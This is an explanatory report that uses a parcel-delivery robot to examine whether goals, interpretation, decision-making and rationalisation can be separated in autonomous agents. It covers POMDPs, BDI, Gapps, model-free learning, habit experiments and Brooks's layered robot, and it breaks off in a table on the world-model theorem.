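# Whether goals, interpretation and decision-making can be separated in autonomous agents

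## What are goals, interpretation, decision-making and rationalisation, and what would it mean to separate them?

An autonomous agent is a system, usually a robot or a computer program, that senses its surroundings and acts on them without step-by-step direction from a person. Engineers and philosophers commonly describe such a system as having goals, interpreting its situation, deciding what to do, and sometimes giving reasons for what it did. Whether these four functions can exist separately, and whether engineers can build them separately, depends a good deal on what the words mean and what counts as "separate".

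Standard definitions of an agent differ over which functions are essential. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven of them. The definition in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook requires only that an agent perceive through sensors and act through effectors, and does not mention goals. Franklin and Graesser (1997) add that it must act "in pursuit of its own agenda". For Wooldridge (1999), an agent acts to meet its "design objectives", which may exist only in its makers' specification.

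### A delivery robot at a blocked corridor

Suppose a robot carries parcels between offices in a building. One morning, its sensors detect an obstacle across the full width of its usual corridor. The obstacle may be a trolley that someone will move in a minute, or a barrier that closes the corridor for the day. The robot can wait or take a longer route.

A goal is a standard by which an agent ranks outcomes. A delivery robot's goal is to deliver its parcel, and the sooner the better. The software may state the goal explicitly, or the robot's design may only imply it. For example, a robot with a fixed rule to turn left at every obstacle may contain no statement about parcels, even though its builders chose the rule because it gets parcels delivered. *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (2013) lists explicit representation of goals among the requirements for an autonomous decision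 maker. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) starts instead from rule-following programs that have no goals, and proposes algorithms by which such a program could find goals that would explain its behaviour. On that account, the program becomes goal-directed only if it then adopts those goals.

Interpretation means turning raw input into an estimate of the situation and of what actions would do in it. The robot uses a camera image and distance readings to conclude "probably a barrier", then forecasts how long each route would take. This doesn't require humanlike beliefs, a point Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also make with a robot that successfully crosses a room without having such beliefs about it.

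Decision-making is selecting one of the available actions, which here are waiting and turning back. *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012) uses a narrower definition, reserving "decision taking" for agents that explicitly maintain intentions, expectations and a record of decision outcomes. It calls choosing from a menu "action determination", and by that standard most software agents only determine actions. The broader definition leaves the separability question open, while the narrower one partly settles it by making explicit intentions part of every decision.

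Rationalisation is explaining an action by giving reasons for it. When the robot arrives, its screen might show "Corridor closed, took the east route to save time".

### The vocabulary of decision processes

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts, which *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018) writes as ⟨S, A, T, R⟩:

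- S is the set of states, the ways the world might be (corridor open, trolley in the way, barrier up).
- A is the set of actions.
- T gives the transition probabilities: T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function, a numerical statement of the goal that scores states or actions.

"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the world reached that state. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action. In an MDP the agent observes the state itself, so the policy is a function from states to actions.

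The robot does not observe the state itself. It sees an obstacle and has to infer the rest, which makes its problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, drew on operations research to treat problems of this kind, and their paper is a standard reference. A POMDP adds a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s′. In place of the state, the agent works from a belief state b, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything observed so far. After each action and observation the agent updates b by a rule that *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2010) gives as:

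$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state before the new observation. The factor O then gives more weight to states that fit the observation and less to those that do not, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

For example, suppose that barriers account for 30% of blockages in this building and trolleys for the other 70%. The camera reports a striped shape, which it does for 80% of barriers and 10% of trolleys. Looking does not change what is in the corridor, so the prediction step leaves the 30% and 70% unchanged. The rule gives the barrier a weight of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the trolley a weight of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Dividing 0.24 by the total, 0.31, gives a probability of about 0.77 that the blockage is a barrier.

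Suppose also that the detour adds four minutes whatever the obstacle is. Waiting adds one minute if the obstacle is a trolley. If it is a barrier, the robot gives up after six minutes and takes the detour, which adds ten minutes in total. If the probability of a barrier is p, waiting adds an expected (1 − p) + 10p, or 1 + 9p, minutes, which is more than four when p is above one third. Before the camera report, the robot should wait (3.7 minutes against 4). After it, waiting would add about 8 minutes on average, so the robot should turn back.

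The general form of this calculation is the value of a policy, which *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) defines as the expected total of discounted rewards from an initial belief:

$$V_\pi(b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \delta^{t} R(s_t, \pi(b_t))\Big]$$

In this formula, T is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and δ is a number above 0 and at most 1. When δ is below 1, later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximises V. If the robot loses one point per minute and δ is 1, maximising V means minimising the expected delay.

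A world model predicts what follows from each action in each state, as T does in the formulas. A planner takes a goal, and usually a world model, and returns actions. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes the conventional deliberative agent as a combination of the two. But a robot can follow a policy without running a planner. An engineer could work out the one-third threshold once, on paper, and store only the rule "turn back if p exceeds one third" in the robot. Planning also takes a lot of computation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that no algorithm can solve every POMDP exactly when the horizon is infinite, so practical planners approximate.

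### Belief, desire and intention

Philosophers of action usually describe agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and a family of agent software called BDI has adopted this scheme. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself, other agents and its environment, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms correspond roughly to the ones in this report as follows.

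| Function | Decision processes | Belief, desire, intention | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reward function R | Desire | Deliver soon |
| Interpretation | Belief state b, with T and O | Belief | "77% likely a barrier" |
| Decision-making | Policy π selects an action | Forming and carrying out an intention | Turn back, go east |
| Rationalisation | No counterpart | The belief and desire cited as the reason | The message on the screen |

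Some of these terms match only loosely. In everyday speech, a person either holds a belief or doesn't, while a belief state assigns a probability to every possibility. An intention commits the agent to one course, whereas a policy prescribes an action for every situation that might arise, including those the robot will never meet. Simari and Parsons's *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* nevertheless shows how to translate intentions into policies and back. Their later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, compares the two kinds of agent on TileWorld, a simulated test environment. The MDP agent did consistently better in small worlds, but not in worlds too large to solve exactly. So the choice of vocabulary has practical consequences even where a translation exists.

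### Two senses of rationalisation

In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson used "rationalisation" to mean an explanation that gives the agent's own reason for acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, that reason combines a desire with a belief. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will turn it on. Davidson held that the desire and belief explain the action only if they caused it. This condition matters when an agent has more than one reason. Suppose the robot also has the goal of avoiding wet floors, and the detour serves that goal too. The message "to save time" is then correct, in Davidson's sense, only if the delay figures caused the robot to choose the detour.

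Psychologists use "rationalisation" for something close to the reverse. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) describes a person who acts first and then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, often going on to adopt them. In Cushman's example, an infant crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without any belief about danger causing the movement. The infant may still infer from this reaction that heights are dangerous, and that belief is true and useful because natural selection shaped the instinct. Reasons supplied afterwards can therefore be good reasons even though they did not cause the action.

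Both senses apply to machines. One robot might compute the expected delays, turn back because of them, and print the figures it used. Another might follow the fixed left-turn rule while a separate text generator, given the route and the camera image, composes a plausible explanation. Both robots could display the same sentence. An engineer could tell them apart by setting the stored probability of a barrier to 0.1 and checking whether each robot still turns back.

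### The intentional stance

People in the building will probably predict the robot's movements by saying that it "thinks" the corridor is closed and "wants" to get to the third floor. Daniel Dennett, who introduced this approach in *Intentional Systems* (1971), calls it the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he explains that the observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. The alternatives are the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as designed. The intentional stance can be applied to almost anything, even a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, but in that case it yields no prediction that the observer did not already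 have. Where the stance does yield reliable predictions that are otherwise out of practical reach, Dennett holds that the system really has beliefs, and *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) extends the label "intentional system" to anything so predictable, "whatever its innards". In a passage quoted in Coyne's *Intentional systems* (2023), Dennett remarks that talk of a computer's "information-store and goal-specifications" gives the same predictions as talk of its beliefs and desires. So a successful forecast based on a belief and a desire does not establish that the robot contains one component for each.

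### Four senses of separability

*Existence separability* holds when one function can be present in a system that lacks another. The left-turning robot selects actions without estimating why the corridor is blocked or for how long, though a critic could count merely detecting an obstacle as a minimal form of interpretation. Conversely, a wall-mounted camera could run the same estimating software and report closures to the caretaker's office without selecting any action.

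*Design separability* is the stronger claim that two functions can be designed independently and then joined without loss of performance. One team might build the camera software that estimates p while another writes the rule that turns p into a route. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes this division in general form, with a filter that computes the belief state and a controller that maps it to an action. Design separability can be lost if the first module passes on less information. Suppose the camera software reports only "closed" or "not closed", switching at 50%. At p = 0.4 it reports "not closed" and the robot waits, which takes 4.6 minutes on average, when the detour would have taken 4. The system still has two modules, but the camera team could not have set the cut-off correctly without knowing the goal and the delays.

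A clean division also changes what engineers can check. Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be bad. They do not try to prove that nothing bad ever happens, which would require a model of the outside world. For the robot, such a proof could show that it never drives into a corridor it believes is closed, but not that the camera is right.

*Replacement separability* holds when one function can be changed while the others stay as they are and still work. Suppose the building's managers decide that battery wear matters more than speed, so the robot should now minimise distance. The detour adds 200 metres. Waiting adds nothing if the obstacle is a trolley and 200 metres if it is a barrier, which averages about 155 metres at p = 0.77. A robot with an onboard planner needs only the new reward function to start waiting. A robot with the stored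 one-third rule will keep turning back, even if its goal file is changed, until an engineer works out a new rule. The two teams may still have designed that robot's estimator and rule independently without loss, so design separability can hold between two of a robot's functions even when its goal cannot be replaced on its own.

Separate modules cannot always be replaced independently either. Suppose engineers train the robot's camera network and its route selector together, and the network passes on a string of numbers whose meaning emerged in training. The two may be in different files, perhaps on different chips, but the old selector would not work with the different numbers from a better camera network, and a new selector would have the same trouble with the old network. Engineers therefore cannot replace one without redesigning the other. Dennett's discussion of the thermostat suggests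 that the difficulty grows with sophistication. Someone can detach a simple thermostat's control mechanism from the boiler and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Once the device has eyes, some geographical information and a choice of fuel suppliers, such substitutions become increasingly hard to make without reorganising the device.

*Identifiability* holds when an observer can work out from behaviour which function contributed what. Suppose a visitor sees the robot waiting at the obstacle. It may be minimising time and estimate the chance of a barrier at 0.2, or it may be minimising distance and estimate the chance at 0.77. Either robot would wait, so the visitor cannot tell which one this is, even if an engineer could easily swap the goal or the estimator of either. If the visitor can see the barrier and assumes that the robot has recognised it too, the choice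 to wait is evidence against the goal of saving time, but that inference depends on the assumption about the robot's interpretation.

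## Can a machine decide without having goals?

There is a simple argument that a machine cannot decide without goals. To decide is to take one option in preference to others, which requires ranking them by some standard, and a standard for ranking outcomes is a goal. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, reaches the same conclusion by defining an agent as a goal-oriented being with a mind, and a rational agent as one that chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals. Rosenbloom counts norms, constraints and reward functions as goals and allows an agent's goals to be implicit, so very little could serve as a counterexample.

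The argument would fail if a machine could select an option without ranking it above the others, or rank its actions without ranking the outcomes they lead to.

### Picking and choosing

In "Picking and Choosing" (*Social Research*, 1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser questioned the link between selecting and ranking. In their terms, an agent chooses when what it takes is "determined by the differences in one's preferences", a definition Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*. It picks when its preferences are symmetrical and it takes one option anyway. The classic examples are al-Ghazali's hungry man with two identical dates and Buridan's ass between two equal piles of hay. Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, stresses that picking is more common than these examples suggest. A shopper can pick between two different cans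 of soup if she does not know the differences or does not care about them.

The delivery robot faces a tie of this kind when the probability of a barrier is exactly one third, because waiting and the detour then both add four minutes. Its stored rule is to turn back only above one third, so it waits. The engineer could have written "at or above one third" instead, and the robot would have turned back with the same added time.

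Many philosophers have doubted that true ties exist, and Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, collects their replies. Leibniz held that some prevailing reason always prompts the will, even if only through perceptions too small to notice. Bruno de Finetti attributed apparent ties to differences that the agent does not know about or that do not affect the result. Jon Elster suggested that a feature irrelevant to value, such as one option catching the eye, breaks the tie. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking back into choosing, and would rather credit people with a separate power to pick. The robot's tie shows, against that objection, that a selection can have a cause without a preference behind it. A "greater than" sign fully explains why the robot waits, but it does not give waiting a higher value than the detour.

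People often handle ties by adopting a rule in advance, such as always taking the left-hand can. Pettigrew calls this a second-order decision, a decision about how to decide. It prevents paralysis and perhaps takes less effort than drawing lots. It also makes behaviour regular, so an observer could wrongly infer that a shopper who follows the rule prefers left-hand cans. Another paper in the Social Research issue considers someone who takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Rational preferences should not be circular, but the paper notes that this pattern does not necessarily show irrationality. An agent indifferent among all three could produce it by picking.

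Still, picking usually happens within a set of options that a goal has already narrowed. The hungry man ranks eating either date above starving, and the robot ranks both of its routes above driving in circles. *Picking and Choosing* therefore shows only that the last step of a decision can lack a standard, not that the decider can lack one altogether. This limit matters in practice because an agent without a preference may either judge the options equally good or have no judgement about how they compare. According to *Randomization vs. Selection*, choosing at random does no harm when the options are equally good, but an agent that systematically does so when it cannot compare them can lose money over a series of decisions. Even that result assumes a standard by which less money is worse. A robot that had no goals and tossed a coin at every junction would be selecting actions, but it would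 have no standard by which any outcome was a loss.

### Situated automata and the Gapps compiler

In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed situated automata, a way of building robots that act sensibly although the running machine contains no goal. The approach is based on an account of knowledge. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) describes the usual view, that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein instead analyses knowledge as a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its surroundings. *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Kaelbling and Rosenschein) says that a machine variable x carries the information that p, written K(x, p), if p is true in every world state in which x has its present value. For example, if a robot's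 bumper switch closes only on contact, the closed switch carries the information that the robot is touching something, although the robot stores no sentence about touching.

Gapps is a programming language for the part of such a machine that selects actions. Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, sets out how a goal becomes a circuit:

1. The designer states a top-level goal. There are three basic kinds: do(a), to perform action a now; ach(p), to bring about p as soon as possible; and maint(p), to keep p true. The designer can combine them with "and", "or", "not" and "if".
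2. The designer supplies goal-reduction rules, each of which replaces a goal with a more specific one.
3. The compiler applies the rules repeatedly until only do-goals are left. The result is a list of pairs, each consisting of a condition and an action.
4. The compiler turns the list into a digital circuit. At every tick, the circuit outputs the action that belongs to the first true condition, or an error signal if no condition is true.

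For the delivery robot, the goal might be maint(not crashed) and ach(parcel delivered). Suppose the rules for delivery reduce to three pairs, in which p is again the estimated probability of a barrier:

- corridor clear: drive forward;
- corridor blocked and p at most one third: stand still;
- corridor blocked and p above one third: turn round.

The rules for avoiding a crash let the robot stand still or turn on the spot if something is within a metre. If nothing is that close, it may make any movement.

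To satisfy both goals, the compiler combines each delivery pair with each safety pair and requires both conditions to hold and both actions to match. Four of the nine combinations can never apply because they require two different movements at once. The other five amount to a short program that drives forward if the corridor is clear and nothing is near, stands still if the corridor is blocked and p is at most one third, and turns round if it is blocked and p is higher.

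This program has no action for the case where the corridor is clear but somebody is standing within a metre of the robot, so the circuit outputs an error. In Kaelbling's terms, the program satisfies the goal "weakly", meaning that every action it outputs is a correct step towards the goal. To satisfy the goal "strongly", it would also need an action for every situation. If the designer gives safety priority, the compiler fills the gap with a fallback that pursues safety alone. The robot will then stand still or turn on the spot when somebody is that close, depending on which of those two entries the compiler put first. Both actions are correct, so their order is as arbitrary as the shopper's preference for left-hand cans.

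Kaelbling and Rosenschein report a proof that the compiler's output always weakly satisfies the goal it started from. The guarantee is modest, because an action counts as a step towards ach(p) if p could still come true later. A robot that stood still for ever would pass, since at each moment the parcel might still arrive. They acknowledge that the definition may seem too weak, but found it difficult to define real progress for every task.

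The finished circuit tests conditions and sets wheel speeds. It contains nothing about parcels or minutes, and it does not compare options. According to Wooldridge's survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994), the compiler does all the symbol manipulation beforehand, and the machine itself represents no symbolic expressions. Rodney Brooks's subsumption robots of the same period, which stacked simple reactions, also worked without a stored goal. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call a fixed goal like the one in the example "nothing more than a specification". They consider it somewhat superfluous to attribute the goal to the agent, although doing so may help the designer think. Kaelbling found the compilation method very useful for writing navigation programs for the mobile robot at SRI International, a research institute in California.

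A robot that takes orders is harder to describe without goals, because "take this to room 12" changes what it ought to do next. Kaelbling and Rosenschein define such changing goals in terms of information. They assume one fixed top-level goal N, for "Nirvana", and attribute the goal p to a machine variable x if x carries the information that p implies N:

$$G(x,p) = K(x,\, p \rightarrow N)$$

If the robot's standing goal is to carry out orders, a memory register set to "12" has, by this definition, the goal of being in room 12. But the designer can always describe the same machine without mentioning the changing goal:

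$$f(i) = f'(\mathrm{extract}(i, g_0),\, i)$$

Here i is the robot's current information and g₀ is its fixed goals. The function "extract" derives the robot's current goals, and f′ takes those goals and the information and returns an action. On the left, f returns the same action from the information alone. Whether the robot has a goal at a given moment therefore depends partly on whether the designer treats the machine as one function or two. Under either description, however, the register is a physical part of the robot that a person can set to 12 or 14.

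A drawback of compiling a goal away is that the designer must provide for every situation in advance. Kaelbling thought that one earlier method, which generated plans for every possible starting situation, produced plans too large for practical use. When there are too many situations to cover, Kaelbling and Rosenschein suggest running a planner alongside the circuit. They also describe an interpreter that applies the reduction rules while the robot is moving. A robot with that interpreter would have an explicit goal and could follow the same routes as one with the compiled circuit.

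### Learned values

Machines can also acquire their rules from experience. A model-free agent stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s and adjusts it after each attempt. For a choice whose consequences all arrive at once, the adjustment is:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(s,a)\,]$$

In this formula, r is the reward the agent has just received and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the stored value. (In tasks with several steps, the bracket also includes the stored value of the situation that comes next.) Suppose the delivery robot loses one point per minute and stores −4 for waiting when it sees a striped shape. One morning it waits and loses ten minutes. With α at 0.1, the new value is −4 + 0.1 × (−10 + 4), or −4.6. After many mornings the value will hover around −8, the average result of waiting at a striped shape, while the value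 of the detour stays at −4. The robot will then turn back, although it has never estimated the chance of a barrier or forecast a delay.

A model-based agent instead stores a world model and a reward function, and calculates values when it needs them, as the robot in the earlier calculation did by putting its estimate of p into 1 + 9p. When the worth of an outcome changes, a model-based agent can recalculate immediately, whereas a model-free agent has only totals from the past and must try its actions again under the new conditions. This is why swapping the reward of a trained agent is not simple.

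Model-free agents are a counterexample to the second step of the opening argument. Such an agent ranks its options by comparing −8 with −4, but those options are actions, and it has no representation of their outcomes when it acts. It needed a reward function while it was learning. Once learning has stopped, an engineer could delete the function and the robot would behave exactly as before.

### Habits in rats and people

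Psychologists test for a closely related difference in animals. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard method, outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed. Experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by using a drug, lithium chloride, to make them nauseous after eating. They then return the rats to the lever and count the presses. The lever delivers no food during this test, because a rat that tasted the pellets again could learn that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Any reduction in pressing must therefore come from the rat combining its existing knowledge that the lever produces pellets with the value it already places on them.

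Moderately trained rats press a lever less for a devalued food than for one they still value, but extensively trained rats keep pressing for the devalued food. Dickinson and colleagues concluded that repetition had turned a goal-directed action into a habit, which the surroundings trigger regardless of what the food is now worth. These rats still have goals, and they may well dislike the food, but their dislike no longer affects their lever pressing.

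Researchers have found the same change much harder to produce in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, some for one day and the others for three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did. De Wit and colleagues later tried five times to produce habits through longer training, twice using Tricomi's task. In one of the other experiments, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, told the students, and observed whether they still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Extensive training did not lead to stronger habits in any of the five experiments.

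Two later teams also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, but they concluded instead that the task creates habits almost at once, because most of their participants had kept pressing for the devalued snack after only one day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment on 107 students with money in place of food, so that after training one of the two outcomes meant a loss. The amount of training again made no difference, but most participants stopped responding for the devalued outcome. Apparent habits were more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions about the change. In the earlier teams' data, apparent habits also depended on how well the devaluation had worked. Behaviour that appears to have no goal may therefore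 serve one that the experimenter missed.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) examined another test, in which responding prevents the reward instead of producing it, and got no better results. A recent paper, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, succeeded with a mobile phone game, in which people became less sensitive to devaluation with longer training. However, an exploratory analysis in the same paper linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour, not to habit, so it is unsafe to assume that psychologists' habits are the same as engineers' model-free policies. The point about machines does not depend on these experiments, because an engineer can inspect a program to see whether it evaluates outcomes before it acts.

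### Choosing without deciding

In *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, Jan Bergstra defines "decision taking" so narrowly that most software agents only determine actions. He distinguishes a decision by its outcome, a tangible piece of information that then guides what people or machines do next. Signing a contract for a second-hand car is a decision, with the contract as its outcome. A driver who brakes at a red light, or a customer who gives up waiting in a shop, only determines an action. Bergstra also requires a decision taker to hold a role that gives its decisions weight with others, and finds it hard to imagine an artificial agent in such a role unless it impersonates a person.

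By this standard, the delivery robot does not decide anything when it turns back. It might if it issued a notice such as "use the east route until noon", explicitly expected this to speed up deliveries, and had the standing to make other robots follow it. Bergstra regards this as an advanced but not impossible feature for a software agent. However, the definition does not separate machines with goals from machines without them. A robot that had an explicit reward function and a planner, but recomputed its route at every step and kept no record, would also only be determining actions.

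Much of the dispute is therefore about what "decision" means. Bergstra concedes that the position needs a "sufficiently exotic" definition of taking a decision. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, use the ordinary broad sense and write that a thermostat makes decisions, although they see no benefit in describing it as having goals and beliefs. Bergstra and Fisher's group could still agree completely about how a thermostat works.

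However "decide" is defined, we can still ask whether a machine stores a goal and whether it evaluates outcomes before acting. Fisher and colleagues give a reason for regulators to care about the answers. A car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit in memory, or because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. An investigator can tell which happened if the car represents both the limit and its goals, but a car that runs on compiled condition-action pairs may contain no such difference to find.

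### Goals fixed by history

A defender of the opening argument can reply that the Gapps robot does have a goal, the one its designer compiled. A heart is for pumping blood, even though it contains no description of pumping, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. In the same way, the robot's circuit is for delivering parcels, and the model-free robot's stored values are for saving time, since a reward for saving time produced them. This view helps explain why the robot is malfunctioning if a loose wire makes it turn back from empty corridors. The wiring alone provides no standard for calling that a fault.

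But the robot cannot consult or revise a goal of this kind. If the offices close and nobody wants parcels any more, the compiled robot will carry on as before unless its designer included a condition for that. Two designers could arrive at the same circuit from different goals. One might want fast deliveries, while the other wants to keep robots from loitering beside barriers and happens to settle on the same threshold of one third. If history fixes goals, the two robots have different goals, yet they take the same action in every situation and by the same internal steps. An identical circuit wired up by accident would have no historical goal, but it would act the same way. A machine's history can therefore determine what the machine is for, and whether it is working properly, without playing any part in how it selects an action.

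If deciding means selecting one action from those available, a machine can do it without a goal in any of these senses, as the coin-tossing robot does. Choosing, in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense, does require a ranking, but a ranking of actions learned from past rewards is enough. A machine needs a goal it can consult, meaning some present evaluation of outcomes, to respond correctly when an outcome's value changes in a way that its designer did not foresee and it has not yet experienced. Decisions in Bergstra's sense require explicit intentions by definition. The opening argument does hold for machines that anyone would want to use, because if a robot's selections are reliably useful, some standard has shaped them, though it may have done so entirely during design or training.

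## Can a machine decide without interpreting its situation?

The coin-tossing robot selects its actions without sensing anything, so a machine can decide without interpreting its situation, though it may decide less well. In the delivery robot's building, a robot that ignored its camera would do best to wait at every blockage, which adds 3.7 minutes on average. A robot that turns back when the camera reports stripes, and otherwise waits, adds about 2.5 minutes. Interpretation saves more than a minute per blockage, but the robot can still deliver its parcels without it.

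In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a robot that navigated an ordinary laboratory with very little interpretation. He later argued that intelligent behaviour in general needs no internal model of the world. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must carry accurate information about what its actions do.

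### Brooks's layered robot

Robot builders of the time usually divided a control program by function. One module sensed, the next turned the readings into a model of the world, another planned, and the rest carried out the plan and drove the motors. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, pointed out that such a robot cannot run at all until its builders have made every module. He divided the program by behaviour instead, into layers that each connect sensors to motors. The builders finish and debug one layer, leave it alone from then on, and add the next on top. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture. His robot had three layers:

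- Level 0 keeps the robot from touching things. Twelve sonar sensors measure distances, and a module discards invalid readings and places the rest on a map centred on the robot. Another module treats each object on the map as a force pushing the robot away, weaker with the square of the distance, and adds the forces up. If the total becomes significant, a module called Runaway steers the robot away. A separate module halts the robot if something is dead ahead.
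- Level 1 makes the robot wander. It generates a new heading every ten seconds or so, and a module called Avoid bends that heading away from obstacles, using the force that level 0 has already computed.
- Level 2 looks for a distant place that seems reachable and sends the robot towards it.

Each module is a small machine with a few states and stored values. The modules exchange messages over fixed wires, with no shared memory and no central controller. A higher layer can suppress a lower module's input, replacing the usual message with its own, or inhibit the module's output, blocking it for a set time. When Avoid sends a heading, for example, that heading suppresses Runaway's command on its way to the motors. If level 1 stops sending messages, Runaway's commands get through again and the robot still keeps clear of obstacles.

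The robot spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. With level 0 alone, it found an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people together could herd it through doorways or between rows of disk drives. It did not collide with anything, although Brooks added that the moving obstacles had been careful to move slowly. Level 2 was unfinished and used a simpler sonar routine because its camera-based corridor finder did not exist yet.

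Brooks's robot sometimes faced a version of the delivery robot's problem. If faulty sonar readings led it to choose a destination behind a wall, it drove forward until the pull of the destination roughly balanced the push of the wall, and stopped. After a few idle seconds, a module that monitored only whether the robot was busy started a search for another corridor. The robot abandoned the blocked route without estimating what was blocking it or for how long, so it would have waited the same few seconds for a trolley as for a barrier.

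Even so, the robot did interpret its situation to some extent. Its sonar map is an estimate of where the obstacles are, and the sum of forces is a crude summary of how crowded the space is. Level 0 does not, however, predict what each action would lead to. Brooks was also not yet hostile to maps. The 1986 paper lists map-making as "of crucial importance" for useful robots and reserves higher levels, not yet built, for planning routes and reasoning about objects. Later designers of layered robots put planners on top. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can move about safely without a central model that every decision has to pass through. It is weaker evidence that a robot can do without interpretation, and wandering is an easy test because almost any direction will do.

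### "The world is its own best model"

Brooks made the larger claim in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". Richens and colleagues summarise it as the view that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action in agents that never learn an explicit representation of the world.

The reasoning is partly practical. A robot that can sense the corridor's current state at any moment has less need to remember or predict it. A stored map shows the corridor only as it was at the last update, and keeping a detailed model up to date takes computation, during which people keep moving.

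*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's remark that critics often took him to be "advocating absolutely no representation". Another passage it quotes describes what he was attacking, the assumption that a robot needs an objective model that identifies each object and tracks it over time. Pengi, a program that Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote in the 1980s to play a video game, used a weaker alternative. It kept no record of the game's individual bees and represented only "the bee that is chasing me now", which might be a different bee from one moment to the next. Pengi still interpreted its situation, but only the parts that mattered for its next move.

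The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), published in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. He agreed that creatures can control "a startling amount of intelligent activity" without reasoning, provided that their perception is tuned to the properties that matter for the task. Brooks's repulsive force is such a property, since it discards nearly everything about a room except what the robot needs to avoid hitting things. But Kirsh argued that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts. The 2025 theorem concerns a related limit, expressed in terms of the number and length of the goals that an agent can achieve.

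### What a general agent must know

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The chances of each outcome do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent always observes the current state. In the terms used earlier, this environment is a Markov decision process without the reward function.

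The agent receives a goal rather than a reward. A goal might be to reach a certain state eventually or in the next step. It can also require the agent to achieve several sub-goals in order, and may let the agent choose between such sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A *goal-conditioned agent* is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

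No real agent is perfect, so the definition allows for a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. If the best possible policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. The definition requires only this level of competence, regardless of the agent's internal workings or training.

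Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain outcome. The theorem shows that an observer can calculate an estimate of P, written P̂, from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome that happens half the time, the limits on the error are as follows.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
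|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

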